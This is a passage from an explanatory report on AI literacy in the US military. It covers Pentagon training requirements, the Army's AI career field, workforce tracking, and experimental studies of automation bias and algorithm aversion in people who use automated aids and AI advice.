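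The Pentagon could measure competence by testing a random sample of users instead of all three million people. It could give them realistic tasks in which the chatbot makes known mistakes, then count how many mistakes they catch and how many correct answers they reject. Researchers have already run a similar test with West Point cadets. A sample of 400 people would estimate the share who catch a given mistake to within about 5 percentage points, since the margin of error is at most roughly 1/√*n*. Comparing people who had taken the free training with those who had not would be a useful start, although the keenest users may be the ones who choose to take it. Assigning the course at random would solve that problem.

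### Baseline requirements a year later

A year after the launch, the Pentagon was still working out what everyone should know about AI. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported on 7 December 2026 that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was developing some "very basic" requirements.

Congress has required some AI instruction for nearly the whole military workforce, but only as part of a course on another subject. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* reproduces a provision that gave the Pentagon a year to add AI to the compulsory cybersecurity training for service members and civilian employees. Security lessons mainly teach people to protect information and networks. They might stop a user from giving a chatbot secret data, but they won't help that user notice that the chatbot has underestimated how much fuel a convoy needs.

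The Pentagon has gone further for cybersecurity staff. Vincent (2026) reported in November that it had made AI a "fundamental requirement" in their training. This follows the commission's approach of matching training to people's jobs, and it may be easier to enforce than a general standard because the Pentagon already has a separate training system for these workers.

The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to an audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By then, more than a million people had used GenAI.mil.

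### The Army's AI officers

The Army established its AI career field, 49B, on 31 October 2025. Officers with a few years of service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025), selected officers were to change fields by 1 October and complete the transition over the following year, and the Army did not announce how many it wanted.

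Applicants did not need a technical degree, but having one gave them an advantage. The U.S. Army planned to give these officers graduate-level instruction and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. Their work will include supply, robotics and helping commanders make decisions faster.

This training puts the new officers near Cruickshank's fourth tier, above the technicians he wanted the Army to train first. The Army is considering opening the field to warrant officers, who would be a more natural source of technicians. The officers' skills would also fade if they spent a few years in jobs outside AI, so the value of their education will depend heavily on their later assignments.

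The Marine Corps' AI fellowship programmes are small. In December 2025 it selected two Marines for an Air Force programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and five for the Naval Postgraduate School (U.S. Marine Corps, *2026.1 ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE FELLOWSHIP SELECTION RESULTS*, 2025). In June 2026 it selected three more for the Naval Postgraduate School (U.S. Marine Corps, *FY26-2 ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE FELLOWSHIP SELECTION RESULTS*, 2026). These ten fellows could advise a headquarters or start a few projects, but they could not support every unit that uses AI.

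The Army has also brought in leading experts from outside. In June 2025 it commissioned several technology executives, from companies including Meta and Palantir, as lieutenant colonels in the reserves to serve as senior advisers in a unit called Detachment 201. It added three more a year later (Sampson (2026), in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). This avoids the cost of training experts and keeps them in practice, as Cruickshank recommended. But executives manage companies, and may not do the daily technical work he had in mind. Some come from companies that sell software to the Pentagon, so the Army must ensure their advice does not favour their employers.

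### Keeping experts

The Defense Innovation Board warned that even the leading technology companies have trouble hiring and keeping AI experts. The Army's AI field is too new to have useful retention figures, but it could lose people to well-paid civilian jobs, as the nuclear navy did in the 1960s.

In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes an AI career track in every service for both uniformed and civilian staff, so that people can move between jobs without losing their chance of promotion. American naval officers who pursued engineering after 1899 had no such protection. The group also proposes funded graduate study in exchange for a period of government service. This would at least delay departures, much as the eight years of service that pilots owe after flight training delay theirs.

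The group's plan for higher pay would exempt AI jobs from the limits on federal civilian salaries. This could help the Pentagon hire civilians, but officers are on a separate pay scale, so the Army would need to offer them bonuses like those the Navy gives its nuclear officers. Even then, it probably could not match what the leading AI companies pay.

In June 2026 a White House memorandum ordered the creation of a strategic reserve of outside AI experts, a way to get help from people who will never take a government job. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the reserve has no dedicated funding and that a later president could abolish it. The group wants Congress to establish the reserve in law and have its members obtain security clearances in advance, because waiting for clearances during a crisis would defeat the purpose. The reserve could help after a major failure or attack,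 but it could not routinely check whether a unit's software is becoming less accurate, because that requires somebody who sees the system every week.

### A workforce the Pentagon cannot count

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit for Congress, found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. It had defined AI "work roles" and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not entered the roles in its personnel records or created a qualification programme, and nobody was clearly responsible for doing so.

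Without this information, the Pentagon can't tell a shortage of experts from a failure to use the ones it has. A unit might need a supply officer nearby who has studied machine learning, but a commander searching the records by job title would not find that officer. Every post already has a two-digit code for its function, though many of these codes are outdated and little used. As a cheap remedy, Georgetown University's CSET proposed that the Pentagon could reuse them to show which type of AI worker each post requires.

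The Pentagon partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations. In August 2024 it promised to assign codes to the AI roles by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information, and all three recommendations remained open. The Army therefore designed its new career field before the Pentagon had a reliable count of the people who could already do the work.

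Coding every post would show what skills the jobs require, but somebody would still have to check that the people in them had those skills. A House draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would require civilians in critical jobs buying equipment to demonstrate proficiency in a set of skills that includes AI literacy. The Pentagon could not accept a completed course or a certificate as sufficient proof. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the draft leaves the Pentagon to define AI literacy, so the rule's strictness would depend on the test the department wrote.

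## Experiments on knowledge and reliance, 1990s to 2026

Researchers can test AI literacy by asking users what they know, or by giving them a wrong answer from an AI system and observing what they do. Psychologists have used the second method since the 1990s, first with cockpit automation and later with AI. They have found that people, including experts, often follow a machine they know to be fallible. Training has reduced some of these errors, but often only the kind it specifically covered.

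### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, an automated aid announced these events and told them what to do.

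The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions about another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | – |
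| All events handled correctly (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the students' overall scores, but barely above the 88 they would have scored by obeying it every time. They correctly handled fewer than half of the aid's 12 failures, while students without the aid correctly handled nearly all of the same events.

On average, the students thought the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith in its accuracy does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The students already believed that automation makes mistakes, so they would have learned nothing new from a short course that taught only that.

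In a second experiment, Skitka tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some heard that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others heard that they had to. The rest also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of each group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

Neither a second crew member nor the "Verify" label reduced errors, and telling students that they must check did not reliably help. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those who heard only that they could check. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission.

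In War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt argue that operators who understand how people come to trust machines can correct their own behaviour. Skitka's result gives this some support, and it is encouraging for short courses because the lesson was only part of the students' initial instructions. But the students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The experiment also counted only errors of omission and commission, so it can't show whether the lesson made students ignore correct instructions more often. The "Verify" label didn't help, which is further reason to doubt that GenAI.mil's reminders to double-check will work.

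### Experts make these errors too

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, because students on a simulator might be careless in a way that professionals are not. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation did not report. They may have monitored less closely because they had seen the automation work so often.

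Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that both novices and experts show automation bias, whether they work alone or in teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that people become complacent about monitoring a machine when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure this. Training can still reduce some errors, since Skitka's lesson made errors of commission less frequent but did not eliminate them.

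Expertise in the task itself does seem to help in some settings. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

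| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. An organisation that tested its staff only on cases the AI got right might wrongly conclude that experience no longer mattered.

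Other medical research finds an advantage for experts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites earlier work in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when computer advice conflicted with it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports the largest effect. In its simulated breast-cancer assessment, the odds of automation bias among more highly trained doctors were about one-eleventh of the odds among less trained doctors. That study was small and used written case descriptions instead of images, so the true effect could be much weaker.

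Experts can lose their advantage when an AI system explains its answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning from the AI made participants more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. When that reasoning was the only explanation they saw, the tutors resisted bad suggestions no better than the public did. Teaching users to read an AI system's explanations is therefore not enough, because the explanation for a wrong answer can be persuasive.

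Some evidence also suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Similar studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. The mammogram experiment is an important exception, since its radiologists were doing something close to their normal job.

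Motivation and effort probably explain some of these differences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. A course might change a user's view of AI, but it can't make checking easier. A staff officer who must open three databases to verify one figure will probably check fewer figures than one who can see the original document beside the AI's answer.

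General AI literacy may still help, but a few hours of instruction about AI cannot replace years of reading mammograms. On this evidence, knowing enemy vehicles may help an intelligence analyst catch a wrong label more than knowing how the classifier works would.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Telling people about failures may have a limited effect, and letting them experience some might do more. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, but students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

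All the students first practised finding faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day, they learned to use the aid and were told that it could fail. The aid worked perfectly during this training for half of the students but missed two of the ten faults for the rest, and the experimenter made sure they noticed. All the students then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed a third.

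| Error in the test | Warned about failures only | Warned and experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The students who had experienced missed faults also checked the system more often when nothing seemed wrong, making about 19 requests for information a minute, compared with 14 for the other students. By the second missed fault, the others had caught up, because they had now seen the aid fail too. Learning from the aid's first failure is acceptable in a simulator, but for an air defence crew that failure may kill somebody.

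The training did not protect the students from the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The students had learned that the alarm might fail to sound, but they hadn't learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had given trainees wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

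A short course should therefore include each important way a particular system can fail. An analyst whose instructor plants wrong labels on vehicles may learn to check labels but not to look for vehicles the software failed to label. Adding such failures need not take long, since two missed faults in an hour of training were enough to produce a large effect. However, the groups were very small, and Bahner and colleagues tested the students on the same day, so their experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

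Checking a diagnosis is only useful if the person understands what the readings mean, which in this experiment required knowing how the life-support system worked. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it.

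Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. Failures had a stronger effect than good experiences. This makes practice failures useful, but an instructor who plants too many could turn people against a good system. Medical educators have begun to recommend the method despite this risk. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests running simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and having clinicians make their own assessment before they see the AI's, but it does not test either recommendation.

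### The curve across nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether a general background in AI changes how people use its advice. They expected reliance on that advice to be highest among people who knew a little about AI, because slight familiarity would make them overconfident, and to return to a more appropriate level among those who knew a lot.

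Researchers surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

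After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change that answer. The survey described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

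Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background by combining familiarity (such as having read about AI), experience (such as programming or using AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions). They then estimated the chance that a person would change an answer after AI advice:

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
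| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise in changed answers from 20% to 25% could reflect more mistakes, more corrections or both. If someone first calls a friendly aircraft hostile and the AI correctly disagrees, changing the answer fixes the error. The measure also counts people who first agreed with the AI and then switched to the opposite answer. The combined curve appears to support the fear that a short course could make wary people overconfident, but it is not clear evidence for it.

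Horowitz and Kahn also report a less prominent result that bears more directly on literacy. Among people who scored below 60% in practice, they looked at cases where someone changed an answer to match the AI's advice. About half of these changes were improvements for people with little AI background, as one would expect from guessing, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it.

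However, few people had a strong background in AI. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the knowledge curve depends on 25 people. The top of the combined curve has a different problem. In the published model, a background score of *x* changes the log-odds of changing an answer (the logarithm of the odds) by

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*².

Starting from 20% at *x* = 0, this rises to a peak of 25% at about *x* = 0.42 and falls to 16% at *x* = 1. But the highest score listed for the sample was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as at *x* = 0. The model supports a rise and fall, but there is little evidence that people who know a great deal about AI change their answers less often than people who know nothing about it.

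Skill at the task mattered at least as much as AI background. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. It makes sense for people who are poor at recognising aircraft to rely more on advice, so teaching them to recognise aircraft might change how they use the AI, even if the lessons don't cover AI.

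Nobody in this study took a course, so the results don't show that a short course causes overconfidence. People who already know about AI may differ from others in education, work and interest in technology, so teaching someone the same facts might not make them behave the same way. The study still gives instructors a reason to watch for overconfidence among beginners.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

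| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed a right answer to match wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were much less prone to automation bias than the civilians, but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The finding on automation bias is well supported, but the one on algorithm aversion probably depends on how they counted.

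The percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which would give about 1,560 rounds for the civilians and 524 for the cadets, close to the actual totals. Only about half of this advice was wrong, so when it was wrong, people followed it at roughly double the published rate. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, they estimated that civilians followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

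Doubling the rates for rejecting right advice gives about 90% for both groups, which is implausibly high. The count probably includes everyone who received right advice and kept their answer, even people who had rejected nothing because their answer already agreed with the AI. The paper's description of its method implies that it considered only advice that contradicted a first answer, but the totals are too large for that. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

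*Adjust for Trust* (2025), another study of AI advice, avoids this problem by examining only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The West Point paper does not report those figures, but its practice scores allow a rough estimate. Civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right and cadets 77%. Suppose that first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate and that exactly half of the advice was right:

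| Rough estimate | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 35% | 10% |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 80% | 51% |

For example, cadets would have received correct advice in 258 rounds and started with a wrong answer in about 59 of them (23%). They kept their answer in 229 of the 258 rounds and changed it in 29, so they kept about 30 of the 59 wrong answers.

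By this estimate, the cadets were better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. But the estimate is fragile. If the cadets actually received right advice in ten more or ten fewer rounds, their figure of 51% could be anywhere from about 37% to 67%. Kahn and colleagues could settle the question by recounting their data. Until then, their finding of equal aversion is poor evidence that education reduces automation bias without affecting algorithm aversion.

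### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and instruction in AI explain the difference, but they accept that they cannot prove it. Several other explanations are possible.

**Skill at the task.** The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, so they had little reason to defend a first answer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for them does not fully remove its effect.

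The civilians and the cadets took the survey three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and chatbots became familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by saying that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of news about AI mistakes could still affect how people respond to an AI's advice.

The cadets attended one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. About 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The analysis adjusted for sex and age but not nationality. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered and received a small bonus towards their course grade. More conscientious cadets may have been more likely to reply.

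The cadets averaged 0.41 on AI background, compared with 0.25 for the civilians, and 14% of the cadets answered both knowledge questions correctly. After controlling for group, AI background did not predict whether a person followed wrong advice. The cadets' average is close to the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve, where people should change their answers most often, but the cadets changed theirs less often than the civilians did. The comparison with the curve is loose because the two studies weighted the parts of the score differently.

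The evidence for general AI knowledge as the explanation is therefore weak. Two quiz questions and a list of familiar applications may not have measured what the cadets had learned, such as when to ask for proof that a system works. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

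Asking how thoroughly a system has been tested is a good habit, and a short course could teach it. It couldn't help the cadets here, because the researchers had made the advice equally likely to be wrong however the system was described. In a real unit, it would help only if the test results were reported honestly and covered the unit's operating conditions.

The West Point study does not estimate what a short literacy course would achieve. Cadets spend years at the academy and study military decisions as well as AI, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any single lesson. A better test would randomly assign half of a group of cadets to an AI course, then give everyone the same task before the other half takes the course. It should also include rounds in which the AI fails to raise an alarm, since Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission.

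### What officers say they trust

Surveys that ask officers whether they trust AI measure attitudes, which may not match behaviour. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many of whom can expect senior posts. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to estimate how much each one matters. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on its technical features, how the force would use it and how people would oversee it.

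This is useful when designing a system or persuading officers to adopt one. It suggests that a course for senior officers should cover oversight and use as well as technology, because officers consider all three. But the survey did not give the officers any AI advice that might have been wrong, so it cannot show whether they would have noticed errors.

Officers may also support a system without trusting it. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss surveys of senior officers and cadets. Lushenko said senior officers had learned to support capabilities they do not trust because military leaders describe AI as essential for staying ahead of an enemy. He also thought training could lead cadets to trust and support AI that directs human soldiers. Henschke, a philosopher, replied that a survey of trust does not show whether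 the system is trustworthy.

The experiments give further reason to distinguish attitudes from behaviour. West Point cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Within the combined sample, a person's trust score did not predict these errors. In the data-labelling experiment, however, people with favourable views of AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. Still, a course that persuaded every officer to tick "trust" instead of "distrust" would look successful in a survey even if the officers caught no more of the AI's mistakes.
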